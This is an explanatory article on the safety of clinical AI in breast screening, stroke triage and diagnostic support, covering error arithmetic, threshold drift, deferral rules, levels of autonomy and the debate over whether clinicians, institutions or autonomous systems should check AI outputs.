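# Human review and real-time auditing of clinical AI in cancer care, triage and diagnosis

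## How errors in clinical AI can kill

Clinical AI is software that developers train on past medical data and hospitals apply to individual patients, to read a scan, rank a queue or suggest a diagnosis. Most of it works on images. By the end of 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what medical devices companies may sell in the United States, had authorised 1,430 AI devices, 331 of them that year. Radiology accounted for 76.5% of the total, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. Some of these products do jobs in which a mistake would do little harm. High-severity clinical AI is the narrower class of systems whose wrong output can cause death or lasting injury if someone acts on it or nobody corrects it. Its main uses are detecting and treating cancer, ranking patients by urgency (triage), and supporting diagnosis.

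The typical product in cancer care is an image classifier that turns each mammogram, an X-ray image used in breast screening, into a number. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) tested one commercial system, ProFound AI, on Swiss screening data in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*. ProFound AI gives each mammogram a score from 0 to 100 for how likely it is to contain a cancer. Someone then has to choose a threshold, the score at which a mammogram counts as suspicious. Other cancer software is used after diagnosis, for instance to help plan radiotherapy.

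Triage software often uses the same kind of classifier to set the order in which staff review cases. Brainomix 360 Triage Stroke, which the FDA cleared in August 2025, analyses head CT scans and alerts staff to a suspected blockage in a large brain artery or suspected bleeding inside the skull (Innolitics, *Brainomix 360 Triage Stroke*, 2025). AI could rank electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, in much the same way, according to *Physicians' perspectives on artificial intelligence in electrocardiography in clinical practice* (Allgårdh, Helgesson and Kihlbom, 2026).

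Doctors increasingly use language models for diagnostic support. A doctor describes the patient, attaches a scan and gets back a written diagnosis, usually with reasons. There is normally no threshold to adjust, and the answer can change with the form of the request. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave the same 20 radiology cases to GPT-4, now an old model, using three forms of request. It got 15 right when asked for a single diagnosis, 16 when asked for step-by-step reasoning, and 13 when asked for a ranked list, counting only the top entry. With so few cases those gaps could be chance, and newer models are stronger, but a hospital that tests a language model with one style of question may not learn how accurate it is with another.

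### From a wrong output to a death

A wrong output cannot harm a patient by itself. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Sebin, 2026) describes five stages between an error and the harm it causes. A weakness in the data or design leads to a faulty output, which a clinician then accepts, questions or ignores. That response changes the patient's tests or treatment, and the change causes harm. People can intervene at any stage to prevent this. A correct output can also lead to harm, for example when software rightly flags more patients than a clinic has room to see.

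The simplest way an AI error can kill is through a missed finding. The software scores a mammogram as normal, nobody orders a biopsy, and the tumour grows until the woman feels a lump or comes back for her next screen. A cancer that appears between screening rounds after a clear result is called an interval cancer. Human readers cause the same kind of delay. In the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Anne Dyson* (2025), a coroner's report on human scan reading without AI, the coroner feared that a reader with a restricted focus might interpret only part of a scan, so that "diagnosis and treatment can then be significantly delayed".

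False alarms harm patients through the unnecessary care that follows. Sebin and Sebin note that a false positive may lead to more imaging, a biopsy, a referral and even treatment. In breast screening, doctors normally do a biopsy before any cancer treatment. The biopsy catches most mistakes, but the patient still goes through a needle procedure and some frightening weeks. Emergency teams have less time for confirming tests. Clot-dissolving drugs can kill a patient who is bleeding into the brain, so misreading a bleed as a blockage is dangerous if the team treats the patient based on that reading.

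Under-triage, or ranking a patient as less urgent than they are, does harm by delaying care. Stroke software such as Brainomix's keeps every scan in the radiologist's queue but moves flagged scans forward, so if the number of radiologists stays the same, the other scans move back. A patient whose stroke the software misses may therefore wait longer than if the hospital had never bought it. The harm is worse if staff assume that a scan without an alert is clear. In a 2022 letter to health care providers, *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion*, the FDA said that some providers seemed unaware that such software only prioritises scans. It added that an unflagged scan may still show a blockage, and that misuse could lead to "misdiagnosis resulting in patient injury or death".

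The harm an error causes depends heavily on whether anyone can undo it. A clinic can cancel a needless appointment, but it cannot take back a dose of radiation or restore dead brain tissue. The harm also depends on how much time is left to correct the error and whether anyone else will look, and these don't always go together. A blocked brain artery does its damage fast, but if the hospital uses the software as intended, a physician will read the scan even when the software doesn't flag it. Breast cancer usually moves far more slowly, but a British woman with a clear mammogram isn't screened again for three years, so a missed cancer may go unnoticed even when there is plenty of time to correct the error.

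In 16 Kenyan primary-care clinics that used a language model, reviewers judged its advice actively harmful in 115 of 1,469 patient encounters, and 67 of those recommendations ended up in the final notes. A later trial with 9,691 patients nonetheless found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days, and the investigators tied no serious adverse event to the model. Sebin and Sebin, who report both results, treat them as a reason to measure outputs, uptake and outcomes separately. The trial offers limited reassurance because two weeks, though long enough to reveal an untreated infection, is far too short to reveal a missed cancer.

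### What the incident records hold

MAUDE, the FDA's database of device incidents, contains a report of a wrong output that was discovered in time for treatment. A patient had suffered a heart attack, and software used a CT scan to estimate how well blood was flowing past narrowings in the coronary arteries. A value of 1 means unobstructed flow, and values of about 0.80 or lower generally concern cardiologists. The software returned 0.83 and 0.92, which suggested no significant problem. A second analysis gave a value below 0.50 for one measurement and 0.74 for the other. The patient then had further tests and an emergency procedure to open the artery. It is unclear from the report whether the first result delayed that care.

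Such records prove that these errors happen but give little indication of how often. Sebin and Sebin cite an analysis of 266 MAUDE reports on machine-learning devices, of which 16% described actual harm and 4% near misses. Nobody knows how many patients those devices had served, so these figures can't be used to calculate a rate, and the reports seldom separate a fault in the algorithm from one in the scanner or in how staff used the device. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025) questions whether MAUDE suits AI problems at all. The database also has gaps for devices of every kind. Kenner (2026), in *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm*, reports on a study that found late, incomplete and inaccurate filings had hidden at least 12,000 adverse events.

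ECRI, a patient safety organisation, ranked AI in diagnosis as its top concern for 2026, and in August it opened its incident reporting network to AI errors, as Taylor (2026) reported in *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*.

### Counting the errors

Suppose that 100,000 women attend breast screening and 600 of them have cancer. (The Swiss programme that Blum and colleagues studied had 130 cancers in 22,673 screens, or about 573 per 100,000.) Sensitivity is the share of sick patients whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it clears. At a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98.5%, the results are these:

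| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Recalled for more tests | 480 | 1,491 | 1,971 |
| Cleared | 120 | 97,909 | 98,029 |
| Total | 600 | 99,400 | 100,000 |

A recalled woman wants to know how likely she is to have cancer, which neither percentage shows. This probability, the positive predictive value, is 480 out of 1,971, or about 24%. Roughly three recalls in four are false alarms, even though the test clears 98.5% of healthy women, because healthy women outnumber those with cancer by 166 to one. The negative predictive value, the share of cleared women who do not have cancer, is 99.9%. About one cleared woman in 800 has a cancer that the test missed.

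Predictive values depend on how common the disease is among the people tested. With the same sensitivity and specificity, about 86% of recalls would be correct in a clinic where one woman in ten had cancer. Overall accuracy is a poor guide when cancer is rare. A program that cleared every woman in the table would be right 99.4% of the time but would miss all 600 cancers.

Lowering the threshold means the software misses fewer cancers but recalls more healthy women. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) reports that, across trials and programmes, recalls fell in some places and rose in others after AI was introduced. It attributes the difference to each programme's choice of threshold and its way of settling disagreements between readers, not to the algorithm.

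These figures all depend on knowing which women had cancer. The correct answer for a case, such as a biopsy result, is its ground truth, and the choice of ground truth can greatly change a result. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran a Google system on 115,973 British mammograms and followed the women for 39 months. Screening had found 876 cancers at the time. Another 336 appeared as interval cancers and 789 were found at the next screening round. The AI had a sensitivity of 91% for the first 876 cancers but 54% for all 2,001, because it flagged only a quarter of those that surfaced later. The first human reader's sensitivity for all 2,001 was 44%. The 91% figure is generous because it leaves out cancers that the human readers missed, though 54% is a severe measure, since some of the later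 cancers may have been invisible or absent on the original images.

Validation means testing, before or at deployment, whether a system performs as claimed on the patients it will serve. It can be limited to accuracy, and few makers also test whether patients live longer or suffer less. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) could link only 34 of the cleared devices to registered prospective trials, and only three to an evaluation of outcomes such as deaths or readmissions.

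### One fault, many patients

A radiologist who overlooks a faint tumour late in the day makes one mistake, and a colleague who reads the same images independently may well catch it. But every copy of a given version of an AI system has the same parameters, so if the system misreads a type of image in one hospital, it will misread that type in the next. Running another copy would not provide an independent check.

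Blum and colleagues show what this can look like. They applied a single threshold, a score of 23, to images from three makes of mammography machine. Among cancers that the radiologists had found, the AI missed 2 of 62 on the Siemens machine and 2 of 20 on the GE machine. On the Philips machine it missed 12 of 33. It gave Philips images systematically lower scores, with a median of 3 against 10 for Siemens and 8 for GE, so many cancers fell short of the line. A separate threshold for each machine still left 8 of the 33 Philips cancers unflagged. No woman came to harm, because this was a simulation on old images in which the AI decided alone, whereas the product is meant for use alongside a radiologist. The numbers are small, too. Still, an average across all the machines would have hidden most of the problem, and a radiologist used to Siemens images could easily take a low score on a Philips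 image as reassurance. (Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or to miss what it did not flag, makes that likelier.)

Because every copy of a clinical AI model is the same, one update can correct them all, but someone has to find the fault first. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 AI devices. Of these, 43 were recalled, and half of those recalls came more than 458 days after authorisation. By then, a defect present from the start would have been reaching patients for well over a year.

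Some faults arise after release through drift, a change in patients, equipment or practice that alters a system's performance. Kelly and colleagues found such a shift when they connected the Google system to two London screening services in 2023, without letting its results affect care. They had set its threshold on data from 2016. At one service the AI would have recalled 11.3% of women, compared with 3.8% for the first human reader; at the other, 12.3% compared with 5.3%. The system still separated cancers from healthy breasts as well as before, but the threshold no longer suited the new images. Among 100,000 women, a 12% recall rate would bring back 12,000, six times as many as in the table above.

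The team reviewed the recall rates after about two weeks and moved to a stricter threshold, which lowered them to 6.7% and 10%. This was a simple real-time audit, which means recording and checking a system's outputs while it is in use, soon enough to stop or correct it. The method suits excess recalls, which a hospital can count the same week, but not missed cancers, because the hospital may not learn whether a cleared woman had cancer until her next screen.

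## How a clinician's check is built into the work

A clinician can check an AI output at several points between the scan and the treatment, and each point catches different mistakes. The choice of point can matter a great deal, as one mammogram from Utrecht shows. In the Dutch screening programme, two radiologists read each mammogram independently, which is called double reading. The first saw nothing wrong in the images of a 52-year-old woman, but the second thought her right breast looked suspicious. The mammogram went to arbitration, which settles such disagreements, and the programme recalled her. She had ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer that has not spread beyond the milk ducts. Researchers later ran an AI model on the same images, and it would have cleared her, according to *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological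 Society of North America.

### Where the check can come

Scanner staff have the first chance to catch a problem. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* describes software that handles some prostate MRI scans without a radiologist. Staff who notice poor image quality, such as blurring, or an output that doesn't fit the scan should send the case to a radiologist and record why.

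The hospital then has to decide when the radiologist sees the AI's output. In a sequential workflow the radiologist reads the images before seeing the output, while in a concurrent workflow the output is on the screen from the start. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and Porter, 2025) describes these as the two main ways of using AI in a supporting role. The sequential workflow lets the radiologist form an opinion without the AI's influence. The radiologist in Utrecht who suspected cancer, for example, would have formed that view before seeing the AI's low score. The concurrent workflow may be quicker, but automation bias can affect the radiologist's reading from the start.

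A programme that is short of radiologists can instead let the AI replace one of the two readers, and call in another radiologist only when the AI and the remaining reader disagree. How a programme handles disagreement affects the detection of many cancers. *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* reports that 23% of the cancers found by screening in Norway had been flagged by only one of the two radiologists. For the woman in Utrecht, the second radiologist's suspicion would still have led to arbitration if the AI had replaced the first radiologist, but if it had replaced the second, both readings would have been clear and nobody would have looked again.

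Radiologists can also read only the mammograms on which the AI's output is uncertain. The Dutch researchers tested such a rule. A radiologist would not have read this woman's mammogram under that rule, because the model's uncertainty was low.

The last option is to check a sample afterwards. In a Utah pilot, software renews prescriptions and sends them straight to the pharmacy. A physician verifies the first 250 renewals in each drug class, and after that the programme draws about 10% at random for a safety review, according to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore. Even if all 250 were correct, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 1.2%. With a 10% sample, a fault has to produce 22 wrong renewals before reviewers have a 90% chance of seeing at least one. Sampling can reveal a pattern of errors, but usually too late for the patient concerned. *Keeping an Eye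 on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting one patient's report, from systemic oversight, in which someone watches many outputs for drift and has the system retrained.

The biopsy after a recall is a further check, but it can catch only false alarms, because pathologists never receive tissue from women the programme cleared.

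### From advice to action

These arrangements also differ in whether the AI's output can take effect without a person's approval. With a human in the loop, a person must first approve or change each output, as when a radiologist signs every report the AI drafts. With a human on the loop, the system acts while a person watches and can intervene. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) uses "human out of the loop" for autonomous AI, which decides and acts without human review.

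Jia and colleagues propose that one system combine these roles, acting alone on cases that meet set criteria and supporting the clinician on the rest. The Dutch rule would create this kind of division, with the AI alone deciding on some women's mammograms and two radiologists reading the others as usual.

Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, divides the range into five levels. A level belongs to one task and one action in a particular workflow, so a single product can have several. Applied to clinical examples, the levels look like this:

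| Level | What the software may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A0: informational support | Present information | Gathering a kidney patient's past laboratory results in one view |
| A1: advisory decision support | Give advice on which a clinician may act | Scoring a mammogram that a radiologist then reads |
| A2: human-confirmed execution | Prepare an action and carry it out once a clinician authorises it | Drafting an antibiotic order for a doctor to sign |
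| A3: bounded delegated action | Act within set limits without approval of each case | Renewing prescriptions in Utah after the first 250 |
| A4: adaptive autonomous management | Manage care over time and adapt the plan | A hypothetical agent that adjusts a patient's blood pressure drugs for months |

Liu draws two boundaries within this range. One, between A1 and A2, is where software begins to prepare actions that are ready to run. A doctor who receives only a suggested antibiotic still has to write the order, and may notice a problem while choosing the dose. If the software has already completed the order, the doctor can release it with one click. Liu therefore asks that the authorisation be explicit, informed and specific to the case.

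When a system moves from A2 to A3, nobody authorises each individual case any more. The Utah pilot makes this move in each drug class when the physician stops verifying every renewal, even if the software doesn't change. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* likewise treats the step from advice to delegated execution as the critical one. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* gives the most weight to whether an action can be reversed, and recommends human oversight before serious or irreversible steps.

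Classifying each action separately can reveal risks that are not clear from a product's label. Stroke software that moves flagged scans up the queue only advises on the diagnosis, which is A1. But it reorders the queue automatically, which looks more like A3, and no clinician has approved the longer wait for the other patients.

### How deferral works

Deferral is a rule by which the system passes cases it is unsure of to a clinician. *Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model* (2026) traces the theory to 1970, when Chow worked out the tradeoff between errors and refusals for a classifier that may decline to answer.

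The software needs to give a measure of confidence as well as an answer. The Dutch model gave a probability of cancer, and the researchers estimated its uncertainty separately because neural networks tend to be overconfident and an extreme probability may still be wrong. If uncertainty was low, the AI's answer alone determined whether to recall the woman; otherwise, two radiologists read the mammogram. The researchers set the thresholds for this rule using half of a collection of 41,469 past mammograms and tested it on the other half.

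RSNA reports that the rule would have cut radiologists' reading to 61.9% of the usual amount. It would have found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 mammograms, against 6.7 with ordinary double reading, and recalls would have barely changed. Under the rule, the AI would have missed only one cancer found at screening, the 52-year-old's. The AI alone would have cleared two other women with cancer, aged 67 and 63, but its uncertainty was high enough to send their mammograms to radiologists. These results come from old scans and did not affect any woman's care.

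Moving the threshold changes both the workload and the number of errors that nobody reviews. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, tested a diagnostic agent, which is software that chooses tests and then names a diagnosis, on the records of 546 emergency admissions. It got 71 diagnoses wrong. The researchers set the confidence threshold at 0.70 so that the agent would keep about half the cases:

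| Rule | Cases sent to a clinician | Wrong diagnoses that nobody reviews |
|---|---:|---:|
| Defer nothing | 0 | 71 |
| Defer when confidence is below 0.70 | 277 | 4 |
| Defer everything | 546 | 0 |

Reviewing the less confident half would expose 67 errors, or about one in every four cases. Reviewing the other half too would double the work and expose four more, or one in every 67 cases. Reviewing only the less confident half therefore looks very efficient for the hospital, but it would miss the errors affecting those four patients.

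All four errors involved the gallbladder, bile ducts or pancreas. In each, one imaging report raised the agent's confidence from below 0.5 to between 0.72 and 0.85. A threshold of 0.90 would probably have caught them, but clinicians would also have had to review more correct diagnoses. One of the four patients had pancreatitis, and the agent had not ordered the enzyme tests that help diagnose it. When the researchers added a test result from the patient's record, the diagnosis stayed wrong but confidence fell to 0.62, low enough for the agent to defer. In such cases, *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) also lets models ask for more information about the patient.

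All this depends on a confidence score that falls when the answer is likely to be wrong. Bao and colleagues tested their agent's score by replacing the decisive test results with normal findings. The agent then deferred nearly every case, as it should, but only 84.3% of the few diagnoses it kept were correct, compared with 98.5% before. Some models do far worse. *Answer or Defer?* (2026) cites audits in which models reading brain MRI scans had an average stated confidence between 0.82 and 0.97 on wrong answers. A threshold of 0.70 would let many such errors through.

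The method of choosing cases for review also matters. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) studied software that outlines structures in images, so its figures concern pixels, not patients. Sending 10% of pixels for review reduced errors by 14.7% with one method and by 43.2% with another.

Clinicians still need to get deferred cases right. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested clinicians on simulated patients with acute respiratory failure. Withholding doubtful AI predictions reduced the harm from automation bias overall, but clinicians more often failed to treat a condition that the patient had. According to *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), they missed more diagnoses and treatments than clinicians with no AI. They may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. A hospital should therefore measure how well its clinicians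 do on deferred cases, rather than assume that they perform as they did before the AI was introduced.

### What makes review more than a signature

A clinician's name on a report doesn't prove that the clinician checked it. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes how Utah's draft legislation of November 2026 tries to define meaningful review. A licensed clinician must judge "the specific output for the specific individual" and be able to change or reject it before the patient receives it. The draft excludes checks on a sample, checks after the output has reached the patient, and checks only that the system ran or a form is complete. It also excludes reviews by clinicians who have too many outputs to check, or too little time or information. Human-on-the-loop systems, in which the output goes ahead unless a clinician stops it,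 don't meet the definition either, but the draft would still allow them under a special agreement with the state.

Duke Health's *Comment* summarises four conditions that van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen set out for human oversight that protects patients: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them, and the practical ability to intervene.

In a reading room, the radiologist needs to know where the threshold lies, which cancers the AI tends to miss, and whether the make of the machine shifts the AI's scores, as it did in the Swiss study. General training in AI would not teach any of this. The radiologist also needs the evidence behind the output. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* says clinicians should be able to inspect the underlying clinical information, which for a radiologist means at least the original images, earlier scans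 and the reason for the examination.

The time a check takes is easy to underestimate. Bao and colleagues asked three intensive care clinicians to predict whether patients would die, and then to review the agent's prediction for the same patients. Their own predictions took a median of 3.4 minutes and the reviews another 1.2 minutes, while the agent took 2.2 seconds. The agent could have finished about 30 more cases during a typical review. The reviews might have taken longer if the clinicians had not already studied the records. If a reading room sets its daily caseload by the software's speed, clinicians will sign off on results without having time to check them.

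A radiologist's authority to reject the AI's output depends on what happens when they use it. If accepting a result takes one click and rejecting it takes a written justification and a conversation with a manager, a tired radiologist has a good reason to accept. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* recommends that institutions specify who reviews, when, with what information and power to override, and how they document the review. Gaube and colleagues warn that bad design can leave people responsible for preventing harm without the means to prevent it.

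Those means are partly technical. A radiologist must be able to correct a report before another doctor acts on it, and move an urgent scan back up the queue. Someone in the hospital must also have the authority and the technical means to switch the system off, as *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, advises. The department then has to work without it. If a screening service had adopted the Dutch rule and cut its staff to match, switching off the AI would leave the remaining radiologists with about 60% more reading.

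## Three views on who should check the AI

Even when a hospital gives its radiologists enough time, authority and information to review the AI's outputs, they may be the wrong people to rely on. Doctors, lawyers and ethicists disagree about who should do the checking. Some think a clinician should decide every case. Others think a clinician's check is too weak a safeguard and want hospitals and developers to be responsible for patient safety. A third group would let AI act alone on tasks where it has passed demanding tests, with experts auditing a sample of its work. Some people hold a mix of these views. W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor at the University of Michigan, would give clinicians a smaller and better supported role for now, but wants AI to work without them eventually.

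### A clinician should decide every case

The main American doctors' organisations take this position. When the American Medical Association (AMA) released a framework on AI in August 2026, its chief executive, John Whyte, said that "physicians have to be in the loop", according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026). The framework doesn't reserve every task for doctors. Advisory Board's *AI and physicians* (2026) lists the responsibilities the AMA thinks should stay with them as technology changes, including clinical judgment, human connection and the safe use of the technology itself.

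Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard make a fuller argument in an *Annals of Internal Medicine* article, summarised in UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026). They concede that AI can match or beat doctors at some tasks, such as diagnosis from written cases. But choosing a treatment after the diagnosis means deciding which risks a particular patient should accept, and they argue that this decision has no single correct answer. Guidelines can't settle it, because they draw on trials whose participants often differ from the patient. For example, an 84-year-old with a small breast cancer and a failing heart may reasonably prefer tablets to the operation that would suit a healthier woman.

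Good doctors therefore often depart from the technically correct answer, and Parsons and Rodman say that someone must be accountable when they do. They say AI can't be, because it has nothing to lose. They think accountability affects the quality of the decision as well as the blame afterwards, because a doctor who is responsible for the result and expects to see the patient again weighs the options differently. They conclude that accountability is the clinician's lasting role, and that a hospital could not hand that role to a machine, however accurate its diagnoses became.

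They add that this ownership is "real only when the clinician still reasons about the decision" and has a stake in the outcome. A doctor who signs 200 AI-drafted reports in a morning is formally accountable but would not meet that condition. Their argument is also narrower than the position it supports. It gives a strong reason for a doctor to decide with the patient whether to operate, but much less reason for a radiologist to check every mammogram, because whether a breast contains a tumour has a correct answer.

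Jolene Ackerson, who worked as a physician assistant in a neurological intensive care unit, gives a reason that would also apply to diagnosis. Ackerson writes for Advisory Board that, more than once, the scans and scores all indicated that a patient was unchanged, but something seemed wrong, and acting on that instinct changed the outcome. Clinicians sometimes notice things that nobody entered into the record. But Ackerson is recalling successes, and doesn't count the times when instinct led to a needless test or missed a decline.

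The British public largely sides with the doctors. The UK government has published the evidence gathered for the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which the country's medical device regulator set up in 2025. In a survey of 2,214 adults, people were most willing to accept AI for administrative work and least willing to accept it for triage and prioritisation. Removing human oversight reduced acceptance of every use, most of all for the riskier clinical ones. Many respondents wanted AI to be at least as safe as the best professionals, while a consistent minority thought it would never be safe enough. A review of 32 British studies found that human oversight was the condition people named most consistently.

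Because survey answers can be hasty, the Health Foundation, a British charity, also commissioned workshops in York, Milton Keynes and Cardiff, where 78 people discussed the subject over three sessions. They too put accuracy and oversight ahead of faster adoption, according to Ipsos' *New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities*. In smaller focus groups, people with learning disabilities set firm limits on AI's role in high-stakes decisions, and unpaid carers doubted that AI could understand emotional context.

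A public health service has good reason to respect these wishes, but they don't show which arrangement would keep patients safest. Most of the studies in the review asked about hypothetical uses. Someone who tells a pollster that they want human oversight may also be picturing a doctor studying the scan, while the hospital plans to give the doctor 20 seconds to approve a report. The public also wants safeguards beyond review by doctors. The workshop participants asked for continuous monitoring after release, and King's Health Partners (2026) reported polling in which 76% wanted official approval and regulation of AI tools used in patient care, even if that slowed their adoption.

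### Hospitals and developers should carry the duty

Suppose an endocrinologist examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and sees a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, use this case to show what doctors take on when they become the safeguard. If the doctor accepts the output, the patient may receive unnecessary and possibly harmful care. If the doctor overrides it, they have to document the decision, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy. If the AI turns out to be right, the override will have delayed the patient's care, and the doctor may be liable. A cautious doctor could easily order a biopsy they think is unnecessary.

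Toro-Tobon and colleagues point out that the FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs. This protects patients only if clinicians who are already short of time and attention can reliably find errors in systems whose workings they can't see. The paper calls that a "fragile assumption". If it is false, clinician review leaves most of the danger in place and moves responsibility from developers to doctors. Companies at a discussion held for the National Commission similarly worried that clinicians would become "liability sinks" who absorb the blame for faults in a system they didn't design.

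Some faults would escape even a careful doctor with plenty of time. *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, in The Regulatory Review, gives Price's example of an algorithm that detected pneumonia on X-rays well at the hospital where it was developed but failed at others. It had learned to recognise features of the original hospital's surroundings instead of signs of disease. A doctor looking at one X-ray and one output would have had little chance of noticing this, but another hospital could have found that the algorithm didn't work there by testing it on a few hundred of its own patients.

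Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026), in *Who's really in the loop?*, a Viewpoint in the *Lancet*, go further and describe human-in-the-loop oversight as closer to symbolic reassurance than to protection. They give three connected reasons:

- AI can amplify existing inequities in health care on an unprecedented scale.
- Some harms fall on people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once. Oversight that assumes a single, neutral reviewer tends to miss these harms.
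- Clinicians work under constraints, including time pressure, that keep them from seriously questioning the outputs. In many poorer countries they have so many patients that the constant human availability such oversight assumes is unrealistic, and relying on it may even add to the risk.

The reason about groups is the least familiar, but simple arithmetic supports it. Suppose an AI system misses 10% of breast cancers in most women but 20% in older women from one ethnic minority, who make up a tenth of those screened. A radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year will see about 30 cancers, three of them in that group. The AI will miss a cancer in the group about every 20 months, instead of about every 40 at the usual rate. No individual could notice the difference, even with perfect attention to each case. A national programme that pooled its results could detect it within a year or two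 if it recorded ethnicity and age and analysed them together.

The Viewpoint draws on the philosopher Iris Marion Young, who held that everyone whose actions help to produce a structural injustice shares responsibility for putting it right, even if none of them is individually to blame. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that current rules instead hold the individual clinician responsible and obscure the institution's part. They propose three remedies. Clinicians would treat the AI's output as one contribution to a discussion of the patient's care. Communities would govern these systems, with the authority to suspend harmful ones. Liability would move from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the tools.

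Some of these remedies would be easier to adopt than others. Properly discussing each case takes clinicians' time, which the authors say is scarce. A community board would need performance figures broken down by group to decide when to suspend a system, and many hospitals don't have them. Moving liability looks the most promising, because the hospital chooses the product and sets the workload, and the developer can change the software. It wouldn't detect errors by itself, but it would give both a financial reason to look for them.

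Price (2025), in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, argues that national bodies and hospitals leave too much of the governance of AI to individual clinicians. In the short term, while clinicians remain in the loop, he wants regulators and hospitals to give them a clear and limited job, with training and continued monitoring. People often disagree about what that job is without realising it. Price (2024), in *Health AI, System Performance, and Physicians in the Loop*, notes that a designer may want the doctor to make the system more accurate, while a patient may want the doctor to put the patient's interests first or protect their dignity. Doctors may want to stay in charge partly to protect their jobs and prestige. Explaining a result kindly takes different skills, and much less time, than checking whether it is wrong.

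### AI should act alone within tested limits

In the long term, Price would stop depending on that clinician, mainly to improve access to care. He told his law school, Michigan Law, that a tool that can do an ophthalmologist's work loses its value for patients who have no ophthalmologist if one has to check each answer. The makers of IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic damage to the retina, designed it for those patients.

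Price therefore wants developers and regulators to test such systems as independent tools, with as little clinician oversight as possible. Otherwise a product may do well in a trial where a skilled doctor corrects its mistakes, and then fail in a clinic that has no such doctor. Once the product is on the market, experts would check random samples of its outputs over time.

In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (*JAMA*, 2026), Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues make the bolder claim that AI alone will often be better than a doctor with AI, even where doctors are plentiful. They argue that generative AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at five cognitive tasks: taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They expect the gap to grow because AI is improving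 quickly while doctors face deskilling, the loss of their own ability from relying on AI. Once AI is consistently better than people at a task, they argue, having a person correct it tends to make the results worse.

A doctor's review could make an AI system's results worse. Suppose an AI system gets 900 of 1,000 cases right, and a doctor overrides it in 60. If the doctor corrects an error in 25 of those cases and replaces a right answer with a wrong one in the other 35, the total falls to 890. The authors cite a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine, in which people improved the results when they were better than the AI at the task and worsened them when they were not. Patients might still gain from the doctor's review if, for example, the 25 corrected errors were missed strokes and the 35 new ones were unnecessary scans.

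Much of the evidence that AI is better than doctors comes from artificial settings, as *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) acknowledges. In one of the main studies it describes, a Google system did better than physicians in 159 simulated consultations. In another, a Microsoft system reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as physicians, who had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. OpenAI's o3, which newer models have since overtaken, put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex real cases, compared with 15.9% for 20 internists who saw 302 of them. A 2023 randomised trial involved treating real patients. People with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, against more than 56 with standard care. Two of the article's four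 authors have a financial interest in AI. Vinod Khosla has invested in OpenAI and in Curai Health, an AI company that Neal Khosla runs.

The physician Sumant Ranji objects that most of these studies measure steps in care rather than patient outcomes. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, he cites the Kenyan trial, in which the language model improved clinicians' records but did not reduce treatment failure. His general point is sound, and hospitals have often adopted quality measures that turned out to do little for patients. But the Kenyan trial is weaker evidence against Emanuel and colleagues than it looks, because they favour AI on its own and the trial tested clinicians who used AI.

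Someone would still have to set the limits within which AI may act. Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Emanuel proposed licensing clinical AI in *JAMA* in April 2026, and Bergman explained the proposal to Penn LDI, a health policy institute. A primary care system would first have to match or beat the median score of recent human candidates on all three parts of the US medical licensing exam. It would then see patients under supervision, as medical residents do, with clinicians reviewing its cases. If it did well, it would receive a licence for a defined range of tasks in that setting, renewable every year or two. It would have to hand over any case that looked serious or fell outside that range. Current models would easily pass this exam requirement, so licensing would depend mainly on the supervised period.

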